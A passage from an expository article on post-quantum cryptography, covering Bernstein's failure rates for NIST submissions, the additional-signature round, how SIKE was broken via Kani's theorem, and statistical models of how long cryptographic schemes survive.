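Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ω is between 2 and 3. A fast version of GeMSS, added after 2017, had n = 177, v = 15 and d = 5. N is then about 2^27, so the attack takes between 2^54 and 2^81 operations, ignoring a constant factor. The original version had d = 10, so the attack takes between 2^92 and 2^138 operations. Bernstein does not count that version as broken, because it is uncertain how large the constant is and how much memory use adds to the difficulty of the attack. GeMSS could have kept a large d, but signing would have stayed very slow.

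These attackers were also competitors. Ding and Petzoldt had helped design Rainbow, and Beullens had helped design LUOV. Ding helped break LUOV two years before Beullens broke Rainbow.

### Bernstein's failure rates

Bernstein set out to measure how well different ways of selecting schemes avoid ones that later fail. He calls a submission broken if a published attack on its smallest parameters needs less computation than searching for an AES-128 key. He considers only the versions submitted in 2017, ignores programming errors, and treats a scheme as unbroken if it is unclear how much computation an attack needs. By November 2023, 33 of the 69 submissions were broken by this definition, and he records a demonstrated attack for 20 of them. Estimates for the other 13 range from 2^35 operations for Lepton to 2^121 for EMBLEM.

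| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted in 2017 | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken after the first competition round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and kept by NIST | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but not kept by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

He compares these results with optimistic guesses, such as that a submission that survives a round of public review has at least a 90% chance of being secure. If that had been true of NIST's 28 picks, and their failures had been independent, the chance of ten or more failing would have been only about 1 in 4,000.

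The last two rows show that NIST kept ten of the 12 submissions that later failed, but only half of the 36 that did not. Bernstein calculates that picking 28 of the 48 at random would have had less than a 1% chance of doing this badly.

That figure probably overstates the case. It is the joint probability that at least ten of NIST's picks would fail and that no more than 12 of all 48 submissions would. Given 12 failures, a random choice of 28 submissions would include ten or more of them about 4% of the time. The failures were also connected, as Bernstein acknowledges. One paper broke LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC, and another broke both LEDA schemes. If each of these groups counts as one scheme, NIST's picks have six failures out of 24, compared with two out of 20 for the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. These numbers are therefore not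 good evidence that NIST chose worse than at random, and they show no sign that it chose better.

Bernstein offers two explanations for the gap, which could both be true. NIST may have favoured fast schemes, and fast schemes may be weaker. Or cryptanalysts may have spent more time on the schemes NIST kept, leaving flaws in the others undiscovered. The way the two rejected schemes, BIG QUAKE and Round2, failed gives some support to the second explanation. In 2020, Mihir Bellare, Hannah Davis and Felix Günther broke both in one paper by exploiting how they used hash functions. An attacker could recover the shared key about as quickly as its rightful owner. Such a simple flaw probably would not have lasted two years under close examination. However, many attacks work on a whole family of schemes, whether or not NIST kept them. The attack on GeMSS also weakened DualModeMS and Gui, which NIST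 had dropped in 2019.

None of the 33 breaks needed a quantum computer, even though quantum computers prompted the competition. Bernstein suspects that this is partly because of the rules. Searching for an AES-128 key takes about 2^64 operations on a quantum computer or 2^128 on an ordinary one, and an attack could qualify as a break by beating either figure. For almost all candidates, the best known attacks were closer to beating the 2^128 figure, so cryptanalysts had more reason to work on non-quantum attacks.

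Bernstein had a stake in the outcome. He helped design Classic McEliece, NTRU Prime, SPHINCS+ and the oversized RSA submissions, all of which he counts as unbroken, and NIST rejected some of them. But he published his data and scripts, and most of the classifications are easy to check. A more serious limitation is that he studied only one round of selection in one competition. The 36% is the failure rate of the submissions NIST picked for the second round, and none of the schemes it has chosen for standards is among the 33.

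### Which families lost most

Sorting Bernstein's list by family gives the following counts, though a few unusual schemes could go in a different row.

| Family | Accepted in 2017 | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattices | 26 | 5 |
| Codes | 20 | 16 |
| Multivariate | 10 | 5 |
| Symmetric | 3 | 1 |
| Isogenies | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 9 | 5 |

Code-based schemes did worst by far. Six of them measured errors in a newer way, called the rank metric, to get smaller keys, and researchers broke all six. Classic McEliece, which is based on a 1978 design and does not shrink its keys, remains unbroken. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in the multivariate family. LUOV and Rainbow both modified UOV to make it more compact, and researchers broke both of them but not UOV itself.

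Lattice-based schemes look much better, with five failures out of 26, but Bernstein gives schemes the benefit of the doubt, and this helps lattice-based schemes most. Researchers published better lattice attacks every year from 2018 to 2023, and he thinks known attacks may already have broken many more of these schemes. Lattice-based schemes would also be likely to fail together, and three of the four algorithms NIST selected in 2022 rely on structured lattices.

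### The competition for additional signatures

With Rainbow and GeMSS gone, NIST had no signature candidates left for its fourth competition round, so in 2022 it asked for new ones, mainly schemes that didn't use structured lattices. By June 2023 it had 50 submissions, and it accepted 40 on purely formal grounds (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, 2024). It kept 14 in October 2024 and nine in May 2026.

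| Family | July 2023 | October 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Lattices | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| MPC-in-the-head | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Codes | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Symmetric | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Isogenies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 14 | 9 |

MPC-in-the-head is a way to build signature schemes from many different hard problems. The signer proves that they know a solution to the problem by simulating a computation shared among several imaginary parties, then revealing what some of them saw. Two candidates built this way, MIRA and MiRitH, merged in 2024.

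Attacks again came quickly, and within weeks of publication researchers had posted breaks of several candidates, including KAZ-SIGN and EagleSign. NIST explained only why it kept the surviving candidates, so the 25 it dropped in 2024 can't be divided into those that were broken and those it rejected for other reasons. Some lattice schemes were probably dropped because the rules required new ones to have at least one large performance advantage over both Dilithium and Falcon.

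Quantum Computing Report listed the five candidates eliminated in 2026 as CROSS, LESS, Mirath, PERK and RYDE. CROSS and LESS were the last two in the code-based group. In 2024, Alagic and colleagues had described the problems behind CROSS as relatively new and had wanted more analysis of the one behind LESS. The other three used MPC-in-the-head, where several candidates offered similar performance. A code-based problem remained in the competition through SDitH, a surviving MPC-in-the-head scheme that relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in a random code.

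NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists the other survivors as FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. HAWK was the only lattice scheme among them, and its designers have since withdrawn it. SQIsign uses isogenies but does not publish the extra information that made SIKE breakable.

The four surviving multivariate candidates are UOV and three variants that add structure to shrink its large public keys, as LUOV had tried to do. SNOVA, whose keys are among the smallest, has the worst record of the four. Researchers broke some of its parameter sets during the first round, its designers changed the parameters, and a second attack followed. NIST kept it because a few parameter sets had survived both attacks, including the ones with the smallest keys. QR-UOV uses a technique that had failed in an earlier scheme, and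 researchers had attacked another of the 40 candidates, which used the same technique. UOV has held up for more than 25 years, apart from a recent attack that slightly weakened some parameters. In 2024 NIST said it wanted varied designs so that one type of attack could not eliminate most of the field, but now that HAWK is gone, half of the remaining candidates depend on UOV.

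## How SIKE survived eleven years and was broken in an hour

SIKE was the only original candidate in the post-quantum competition that used isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. It was slow, but its smallest version had public keys of 330 bytes, compared with 800 for Kyber-512. It was a KEM based on the SIDH (supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman) key exchange, which David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. On 30 July 2022, two mathematicians at KU Leuven in Belgium released *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022), with a program that recovered a SIKE private key in 62 minutes on a single processor core.

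In July 2020 NIST made SIKE an alternate in the third round of its competition. SIKE was never a finalist, though news reports sometimes call it one. On 5 July 2022 NIST moved it to the fourth round, and the attack came 25 days later. No standard included SIKE at that point, but Google and Cloudflare had already tried it in browsers.

### Two secret walks

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 6x² + x, where x and y come from a finite number system. Two points on a curve can be added to get a third. SIDH uses a special type of elliptic curve, called supersingular. These curves can be pictured as a map with one dot for each curve. For the smallest version of SIKE, the map has about 2^430 dots.

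Isogenies are the roads between the dots. Alice and Bob, who want to agree on a key, use different road networks that connect the same dots. They start at the same public dot. Alice takes 216 steps on her roads, with two ways forward at almost every dot, and announces her endpoint. Bob takes 137 steps on his roads, with three ways forward each time, and announces his endpoint. Then each goes to the other's endpoint and repeats their own walk from there. They finish at the same dot, which gives them their shared key. An eavesdropper knows the start and both endpoints but neither walk.

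The hard part is repeating a walk from a different starting point. If Alice went left at the start, she can't tell which road counts as left at Bob's endpoint. Bob can't publish his whole isogeny to help her, because anyone could then read off his walk. Jao and De Feo instead had each side publish two extra points, which contain just enough information for the other side to translate its directions.

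Older isogeny-based exchanges did not need extra points. Jean-Marc Couveignes proposed one in 1997, and Alexander Rostovtsev and Anton Stolbunov rediscovered it in 2006. In their scheme the order of the walks didn't matter, so Alice could follow her directions from any dot. But in 2010 Andrew Childs, Jao and Vladimir Soukharev found a quantum attack that exploited this symmetry. SIDH switched to curves without the symmetry, so it needed the extra points to compensate.

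### The exchange in symbols

The public parameters are a prime p = 2^a·3^b − 1, where 2^a and 3^b are about equal, and a starting curve E. The smallest version of SIKE, with a = 216 and b = 137, is called SIKEp434 because p is 434 bits long.

Some points on E give zero when multiplied by 2^a, which means adding 2^a copies of the point together. Each is a combination of two public points, P_A and Q_A. The points that give zero when multiplied by 3^b are likewise combinations of P_B and Q_B.

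An isogeny respects addition, so the image of a sum is the sum of the images. The points that it sends to zero form its kernel, and anyone who knows the kernel can compute the isogeny. Choosing a secret walk therefore means choosing a secret kernel:

1. Alice picks a secret number s_A below 2^a and computes A = P_A + s_A·Q_A. The multiples of A form the kernel of her secret isogeny φ_A, which leads from E to a new curve E_A.
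2. She publishes E_A and the points φ_A(P_B) and φ_A(Q_B).
3. Bob picks a secret number s_B below 3^b and computes B = P_B + s_B·Q_B, which gives him φ_B and E_B. He publishes E_B, φ_B(P_A) and φ_B(Q_A).
4. Alice computes φ_B(P_A) + s_A·φ_B(Q_A). Because φ_B respects addition, this equals φ_B(A), the point she needs to repeat her walk from E_B. Bob does the same from E_A.

The two final curves are the same apart from relabelling. Alice and Bob each compute the j-invariant, a number that identifies the curve, and use it as their shared secret.

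Step 4 needs the published points, but they reveal a lot to an attacker. From φ_B(P_A) and φ_B(Q_A), anyone can compute where φ_B sends every combination of P_A and Q_A, which is about p points in all. The attacker also knows the length of Bob's walk. Mathematicians had long studied the problem of finding an isogeny between two given curves. Breaking SIDH is a different and possibly easier problem because the attacker has this extra information. Kutas (2022) noted in *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems* that this problem arises only in SIDH and its variants. SIKE's security proof assumed that this special problem was hard.

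### Warnings and reassurance

Until 2022, the best attack on SIKE's actual parameters ignored the extra points. Alice has about 2^a possible walks, or roughly √p. An attacker can list every curve she could have reached halfway and every curve half a walk back from her endpoint, then look for a curve in both lists. Each list has about p^(1/4) entries, or 2^108 for SIKEp434. A quantum version takes about p^(1/6) steps, or 2^72.

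Both methods also need an enormous amount of memory. Researchers who examined this memory requirement concluded that the attacks would be harder to carry out than SIKE's designers had assumed. Years of public analysis had therefore made SIKE look stronger, and in 2019 the designers reduced the prime for the lowest security level from 503 bits to 434.

Other researchers had been finding ways to use the extra points. In 2016 Steven Galbraith, Christophe Petit, Barak Shani and Yan Bo Ti described an attack on anyone who reuses their SIDH key. In each new exchange, the attacker sends slightly altered points and learns about one bit of the key by seeing whether the exchange succeeds. SIKE prevented this by having the key's owner recompute the other side's message and reject it if the two didn't match.

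In 2017 Petit showed that the points could help an attacker even when both sides followed the protocol. His attack worked if one side's walk was much longer than the other's, because the points then contained a lot of information about the shorter secret walk. In 2021 Victoria de Quehen and six colleagues, including Petit, Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny, reduced the imbalance that the attack needed. They completely broke a version of SIDH that let six or more people agree on a key. SIKE was safe from both attacks because its walks were almost equal in length, with 2^216 possibilities for Alice and about 2^217 for Bob.

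Researchers could break versions increasingly close to SIKE, but they couldn't measure their progress by counting rounds, as they could with a cipher. Nobody knew how far Petit's method was from breaking SIKE, or whether it ever could.

Craig Costello, a member of the SIKE team, gave the optimistic view in 2021 in *The case for SIKE*, written for SIDH's tenth anniversary. He argued that estimates of the computation needed for an attack on ordinary computers had risen, and that quantum computers did not seem to help much. He also presented two challenge instances, with prizes of $5,000 and $50,000 from his employer, Microsoft. They used primes of 182 and 217 bits, so the standard attack would take about 2^45 and 2^54 steps. Costello urged the designers of other schemes to publish similar challenges.

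Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the smaller challenge within months. They used the two-list attack, which took up to ten years of processor time and 256 terabytes of storage. Their result agreed well with the estimates and so seemed to confirm them, but the challenges had measured progress only with that method. A year later, Castryck and Decru's program used a different method to solve the same challenge in about four minutes.

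### How the attack checks a guess

Castryck and Decru's attack recovers Bob's walk from the beginning, usually one step at a time. Because it can check each step separately, it doesn't have to search through all 3^137 possible complete walks.

Suppose the attacker guesses Bob's first step and arrives at a curve E_1. If the guess is right, the rest of Bob's walk leads from E_1 to E_B and takes the images of P_A and Q_A on E_1 to the points Bob published. If the guess is wrong, no walk of the right length does this. The attacker needs to tell whether the guess is right without finding the rest of the walk.

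The degree of an isogeny is the number of points in its kernel, and k of Bob's steps together have degree 3^k. The attacker builds a second isogeny, from E_1 to an extra curve C, and chooses its degree so that it and 3^k add up to a power of two. If Bob had three steps left and the attacker used 2^6, the second isogeny would need degree 64 − 27 = 37.

With real parameters, this degree is around 200 bits long and may have very large prime factors, which would normally make computing an isogeny of that degree infeasible. SIKE's starting curve makes it easier because the curve has a simple map to itself, 2i, which behaves like twice the square root of −1. Taking u times a point and adding v times its image under 2i gives an isogeny of degree u² + 4v². For degree 37, which equals 1² + 4·3², the attacker can use u = 1 and v = 3, then transfer the result along the guessed steps to E_1. Not every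 number has this form, but the attacker can adjust the powers of two and three until the degree does.

The attacker then combines C and E_B into a surface on which each point is a pair of points, one from each curve. Pairing Bob's published points with the matching points on C defines a walk through other surfaces. The first step fuses the two curves into a surface that is no longer a pair of curves but the Jacobian of a more complicated curve, of genus 2. Almost all the surfaces that the walk could reach are fused. Sutherland (2022) gives counts of about p³/2880 fused surfaces and p²/288 pairs in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, so a random surface is a pair with probability about 10/p, which is less than one in 10^129 for SIKEp434.

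In 1997 the mathematician Ernst Kani worked out when such a walk ends at a pair. His theorem implies that if the guess is right, the last step splits the fused surface into two elliptic curves again. If the guess is wrong, the surface almost certainly stays fused. The theorem applies when the two degrees add up to the order of the points that define the walk, which is why 27 and 37 must sum to 64. To test a guess, the attacker only has to check the determinant of a 3 × 3 table of numbers, which the formula for each new surface divides by and which is zero exactly when the surface splits.

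In Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*, Jao said that the test of whether a guess is right is "almost like a homing signal". For SIKEp434, the attacker must guess the first two steps together, which takes up to nine tests. Each later step has three possible directions. It takes one test if the first guess is right and two if it is wrong, because ruling out two directions leaves only the third. *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (Pope, 2022) gives a formula for the average number of tests, which works out at about 230.

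### From an hour to 22 seconds

Castryck and Decru wrote their program for Magma, an expensive, closed-source algebra system that many cryptographers could not use. Giacomo Pope, of the security company NCC Group, set out to rewrite it in the free system SageMath so that anyone could check the result. One step, solving a system of equations, was far too slow in SageMath until Rémy Oudompheng saw how to avoid the equations and joined him. They had a working version about a day after Pope started, and within ten days of the attack's publication their version ran faster than the original. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) reported that the Magma version had also become several times faster by the following spring.

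| Prime | Use | Castryck and Decru, July 2022 | Pope, August 2022 | Castryck and Decru, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 bits | Microsoft challenge | 4 min | – | 55 s |
| 217 bits | Microsoft challenge | 6 min | 2 min | 85 s |
| 434 bits | SIKE, NIST level 1 | 62 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| 503 bits | SIKE, NIST level 2 | 2 h 19 min | 15 min | 20 min |
| 610 bits | SIKE, NIST level 3 | 8 h 15 min | 25 min | 55 min |
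| 751 bits | SIKE, NIST level 5 | 20 h 37 min | 1–2 h | 3 h 15 min |

All the times are for a single core. Castryck and Decru used a server processor, and Pope used a laptop. In the VaNTAGe seminar talk *An efficient key recovery attack on Supersingular Isogeny Diffie-Hellman* (October 2022), Castryck said that further work on the SageMath program had reduced the time for level 1 to 22 seconds.

Longer keys would not have protected SIKE. Going from security level 1 to level 5 multiplied the work of the old attack by about 2^79, but it multiplied the running time of the new attack by only about 20. In the new attack, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and each test becomes only moderately slower.

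### Eleven days to rule out a repair

A user named Doge Protocol (2022) reported the attack on NIST's public mailing list the day it appeared, in a post titled *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Jao replied within a quarter of an hour that the result was "legitimate, and very impressive". The attack relied on the map 2i, which the attacker has only because SIKE's starting curve is special. Jao pointed to a possible repair from Costello's 2021 paper, which had suggested generating a random starting curve, with no known maps of this kind, as part of each public key. He warned that more analysis might show that the attack did not need a special starting curve.

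Castryck and Decru already had partial results in this direction. *An attack on SIDH with arbitrary starting curve* (Maino and Martindale, 2022), submitted on 8 August, described an attack that needed no special map. The attack was slower in principle than Castryck and Decru's, but it reduced SIKE's security considerably. The paper also showed how to avoid guessing each step. The walk through surfaces is an isogeny between pairs of curves that can be written as a 2 × 2 table of ordinary isogenies, one of which comes directly from the secret. After a single successful walk, the attacker can recover most or all of the key from this table.

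Two days later, Robert (2022) ruled out the repair in *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time*. The special map had helped build an isogeny of a given degree c when c = u² + 4v² for whole numbers u and v. No such u and v exist for c = 32 − 9 = 23, for example. But on every curve, multiplying the points by a whole number k gives an isogeny of degree k² from the curve to itself. Lagrange proved in 1770 that every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, and 23 = 3² + 3² + 2² + 1². Robert took four copies of each curve and arranged multiplications by 3, 3, 2 and 1, with suitable signs, in a 4 × 4 table. Applied to the four copies, this table takes the place of the missing isogeny of degree 23.

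Robert's attack uses four copies of each of the two curves, so it works in eight dimensions instead of two, which makes it awkward to run. But he proved that its running time grows only polynomially with key length, whatever the starting curve. Castryck and Decru's original analysis had relied on unproved assumptions about how often suitable numbers occur. On the evening of 10 August, Christopher Peikert told NIST's mailing list that a new two-page paper claimed to break the repaired version.

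### Why it took so long

None of the mathematics was new. Kani's theorem was 14 years older than SIDH. Everett Howe, Franck Leprévost and Bjorn Poonen published the formulas for fusing two curves in 2000, and the formulas for the later steps go back to the nineteenth century. Quanta Magazine reported that once Castryck and Decru found the theorem, they needed only a day or two to work out the attack.

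Researchers had also paid attention to the weak point. Sutherland noted two days after the attack that the extra points had always been a concern. Martindale and Panny's 2019 paper *How to not break SIDH* explained which obvious ideas fail, to save other attackers time. But the researchers who tried to exploit the points mostly worked with maps between single curves. Kani's theorem was about counting certain curves of genus 2, so a cryptographer looking for attacks on elliptic curves had little reason to read it.

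Some people knew both subjects, but they were mostly trying to build cryptographic tools. Decru's approach came from an idea he had two years earlier for building a new tool from isogenies. The idea didn't work, but it made him think the same technique might be useful for an attack. Kristin Lauter, who had helped found isogeny-based cryptography and had also worked on these surfaces, told Quanta Magazine, "So shame on me for not thinking about it".

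Maino and Martindale's paper came nine days after the first attack, but the two discoveries were not fully separate. Luciano Maino had been an intern at Leuven and had worked with Castryck and Decru on a related project that used similar ideas. In *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Maino, Martindale and colleagues describe their work as only "semi-independent". The second discovery is therefore weaker evidence that someone would soon have broken SIKE anyway, though that may be true.

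More effort from the same specialists would probably not have helped much, because they lacked a theorem from a neighbouring field. NIST's competition attracted many cryptanalysts, but it could not ensure that anyone who knew Kani's work would look at SIKE. Microsoft's prize did not bring that knowledge to SIKE either, since Decru started from a design problem. NIST had preferred Kyber for its first standard but was still considering SIKE as an addition, and the competition kept SIKE under review long enough for the break to come before standardisation. It is hard to tell from one case whether that was good planning or luck.

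### What survived, and how the attack became a tool

The attack needs the extra points and an isogeny of known, fixed degree. Two related schemes, B-SIDH and Séta, also published such points, and the attack broke them too. It does not apply to CSIDH, a key exchange from 2018, or SQIsign, a signature scheme still in NIST's competition, because neither publishes these points. CSIDH doesn't need them because it uses an older idea, a system in which the order of the walks makes no difference. But it is still exposed to the kind of quantum attack that led Jao and De Feo to design SIDH.

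Some researchers tried to repair SIDH itself. Within days of the attack, Tomoki Moriya proposed hiding the degrees of the isogenies, and later versions altered the published points as well. These repairs need primes thousands of bits long, so they lose the small keys that made SIKE attractive.

The attack has been more useful as a building block. An isogeny of huge degree is hard to write down and slow to compute, unless its degree is a product of small primes. In *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time*, Robert (2023) presented the SIDH attack as a way around this. A few known values determine an isogeny, much as enough points on a graph determine a polynomial. Traditional interpolation takes time roughly proportional to the degree, which is infeasible for a degree like 2^217. Kani's theorem lets anyone who has the right few values make the isogeny part of a larger one in several dimensions, whose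 degree is a power of two. They can then compute the original isogeny in time proportional to the number of digits in the degree.

Designers soon put this to use. In 2023 Andrea Basso, Maino and Pope published FESTA, an encryption scheme in which the recipient decrypts a message by running a version of the attack. The sender disguises the extra points so that only someone with the private key can restore them and run the attack. SQIsign's designers also rebuilt their scheme around two-dimensional isogenies. The version they submitted for the second round of NIST's signature competition signs many times faster than the original and has shorter signatures.

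## How long it takes to break a published scheme

SIDH, the key exchange inside SIKE, lasted eleven years before a practical attack broke it. Other well-known schemes have lasted from one to 22 years, and a few designs from the 1970s remain unbroken.

### Fifteen schemes and their dates

For each scheme, the table gives the first theoretical attack and the first practical break. A theoretical attack here means a published attack that beats the full scheme's claimed strength.

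| Scheme | Kind | Published | Theoretical attack | Practical break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Public-key encryption and signatures | 1977 | None at adequate key sizes | None at adequate key sizes |
| McEliece | Code-based encryption | 1978 | None at current key sizes | None at current key sizes |
| Merkle–Hellman (basic version) | Knapsack encryption | 1978 | 1982 | 1982 |
| FEAL-4 | Block cipher | 1987 | 1988 | 1988 |
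| Matsumoto–Imai | Multivariate encryption | 1988 | 1995 | 1995 |
| MD4 | Hash function | 1990 | 1996 | 1996 |
| MD5 | Hash function | 1992 | 2004 | 2004 |
| RC4 | Stream cipher | 1994 | 1997 | 2001 |
| SHA-1 | Hash function | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 |
| AES | Block cipher | 1998 | 2011 | None |
| SFLASH | Multivariate signature | 2001 | 2007 | 2007 |
| NTRUSign | Lattice signature | 2003 | 2006 | 2006 |
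| Rainbow | Multivariate signature | 2005 | 2020 | 2022 |
| SIDH | Isogeny key exchange | 2011 | 2022 | 2022 |
| HAWK | Lattice signature | 2022 | 2026 | None |

In eight of the 11 practical breaks, the theoretical attack came in the same year as the practical one, so users had no period in which the scheme was broken on paper but still safe to use. Five of those eight were public-key schemes. The European project NESSIE selected SFLASH in 2003, and four years later researchers could forge its signatures in about a second each, after a few minutes of preparation. Each NTRUSign signature revealed a little about the private key, and about 400 signatures were enough to recover it. The designers' countermeasure, which added small random errors, was broken in 2012.

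RC4 can be dated from 1987, when Ron Rivest designed it, or from 1994, when somebody leaked it. His company kept it secret until the leak, so outsiders had less time to study it than the 1987 date suggests. The 2001 break exploited the way early Wi-Fi encryption fed keys into RC4. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) describes RC4 as the last cipher to suffer a catastrophic break. The HAWK row comes from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), the attack is practical only against HAWK's challenge instance.

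RSA and McEliece have survived partly because their users moved to larger keys. In *The Crypto Bomb Is Ticking*, Schneier recalled a 1977 prediction that nobody would ever factor a 129-digit number, but somebody did in 1994. Researchers broke McEliece's original key size in 2008. For RSA, *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* now lists 3,072 bits for at least ten years of protection and 15,360 bits for thirty to fifty. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer would break RSA at any of these sizes, so RSA remains unbroken only because nobody has built one.

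### MD5: eleven years of warnings

Rivest published MD5 in 1992 and conjectured that finding a collision, two inputs with the same output, would take 2^64 operations. The next year Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a flaw in its compression function, the component that MD5 applies to each block of a message. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in this component, but only by choosing the starting value, which is fixed in MD5. He and two colleagues then warned that the same techniques would probably produce collisions in MD5 itself, but most users kept using it. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented real collisions, which took about an hour to find on a large IBM computer, and by 2006 a laptop could find one in under a minute. In 2008 a team used 200 PlayStation consoles to forge a certificate that let them impersonate any website. In 2012 analysts discovered that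 the espionage software Flame had been using MD5 collisions since at least 2010. Bernstein recounts that its developers used an unpublished variant of the attack, which they may have found before the academics found theirs.

### SHA-1: twelve years from theory to practice

SHA-1 was in a better position, because its theoretical attack came long before the practical one. The US government published the function in 1995. Finding a collision should have taken 2^80 operations, but in February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack that needed 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer. Schneier (2005), in *February 2005 Archives*, called it the first attack on SHA-1 faster than brute force and repeated his earlier advice to replace the function. William Burr, in *Cryptographic Hash Standards*, wrote for NIST that some applications should no longer use MD5 or SHA-1. Nobody produced a collision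 until 2017, when Marc Stevens and colleagues made two different PDF files with the same fingerprint, using roughly 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time. Browsers finished dropping SHA-1 certificates only that year, so the change took nearly all of the twelve years between the two attacks. By 2020 researchers could make a more dangerous kind of collision for less than $100,000.

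Mironov wrote in *Hash functions* (2005) that treating MD5 and SHA-1 as black boxes had been defensible until 2004, since they seemed to have withstood years of intense scrutiny. That is a little generous to MD5, given the warnings of 1993 and 1996. Neither function has failed completely, because nobody can in practice find a second input that matches the fingerprint of a given file, which is much harder than finding a collision.

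### What waiting can rule out

Five of the 15 AES candidates were broken early. Bernstein used this as a first estimate of the chance that a new scheme is broken within a year, p(12) ≈ 1/3, and said the estimate needed far more data. With only 15 ciphers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The post-quantum candidates were broken at a similar rate in their first competition round.

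The simplest way to extend this estimate is to assume that the risk never changes. The hazard h is the yearly rate at which the surviving schemes fail. If it is constant, the share still standing after t years is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

A one-in-three chance of a break in the first year corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.4 per year. At that rate, 13% of schemes would remain unbroken after five years, equivalent to about two of the 15 AES candidates.

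The AES finalists lasted much longer. All five remain unbroken 27 years after NIST named them, leaving aside related-key attacks and attacks only slightly faster than trying every key. With a hazard of 0.4 per year, the chance of all five lasting even five years would have been e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000.

A record with no breaks still gives an upper limit on the hazard h. If a group of schemes has been public for N scheme-years in total, the chance of seeing no breaks is e^(−hN). This drops to 5% when hN is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on h is roughly 3/N.

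| Record without a break | Scheme-years | Upper limit on yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| One scheme, five years | 5 | 60% |
| Six CAESAR winners, 59 months | 29.5 | 10% |
| Five AES finalists, 27 years | 135 | 2.2% |

The CAESAR row uses Bernstein's observation in January 2024 that nothing had gone wrong "publicly", a word he stressed, with any of the winning ciphers. At a hazard of 10% a year, about 40% of such ciphers would still be broken in the next five years. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take 300 scheme-years without a break.

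This method works only if the schemes were chosen before the waiting period began. Adding up the ages of RSA, McEliece and AES would bias the result, because they are famous partly for having survived. Bernstein points out a related problem in judging competitions. Any process that rejects broken schemes has a perfect record on the day it makes its selection, so finding out how good the selection was takes years of further attacks.

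### Does every scheme fall eventually?

Bernstein's model allows some schemes to be secure forever. In *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks*, Brown (2021) assumed instead that every scheme is breakable. In Brown's model, the chance that somebody has found a break by time t is 1 − e^(−At), where A is a rate specific to each scheme and t measures how much thought people have put into attacking it.

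Bernstein objects that this model makes no testable predictions, because a broken scheme confirms it and an unbroken one can be explained by saying that people have not yet thought hard enough. He is right about individual schemes. If thought accumulates steadily and A is 0.001 per year, a scheme has a 95% chance of lasting 50 years, and we could not use any existing record to distinguish it from an unbreakable one.

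The assumption makes more sense as a precaution. Someone who bases an estimate on it will never conclude that a scheme is perfectly safe, which is useful if their secrets must last for decades. It also separates the claim that no feasible attack exists from the claim that no one will find one, which cryptographers often treat as the same. Years of failed attacks are better evidence for the second claim than for the first.

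### Why the risk seems to fall with age

In *Crypto horror stories*, Bernstein and Lange (2020) counted attacks on eight of the 69 post-quantum candidates by the end of 2017, within days of the candidates' publication. The hazard rate was about 0.33 a year during the first competition round and about 0.06 a year among the survivors over the next five years. Because the later rate covers only survivors, the drop does not necessarily mean that a scheme becomes safer as it ages.

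The same pattern can appear even if no scheme becomes safer. Suppose that 40 of 100 new schemes are weak, each with a 75% chance of being broken each year, and the other 60 are strong, each with a 2% chance. In the first year, 30 weak schemes and about one strong scheme are broken, so the failure rate is 31%. Among the schemes still unbroken at the start of each later year, the rate is 13% in the second year, then 5%, 3% and about 2% in the fifth. The rate falls because fewer of the remaining schemes are weak.

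Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the same problem in studies of how long AI systems can work before making a fatal mistake, where a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate seem to decline during a task. Cryptographic schemes probably vary at least as much as the ones in the example. Designers have proposed a long series of simple identification protocols (HB, HB+, HB++ and so on), and each was broken within a year, while McEliece is 48 years old.

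Part of the decline may be real, because cryptanalysts try the obvious techniques first and eventually run out of them. But they also lose interest in old schemes, which lowers the rate of published breaks without making those schemes safer. Data on when schemes broke are not enough to separate these two causes from the effect of weak schemes breaking early and leaving the stronger ones.

Estimates of a typical lifetime suffer from the same selection. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, collected 22 well-known schemes, ten of them broken, and estimated a survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time a scheme is broken, this method multiplies the curve by the share of schemes under observation just before the break that remain unbroken after it. The curve falls below 50% at 22 years, but with only ten breaks, Gupta and Rana could only place survival at that age between 26% and 77%.

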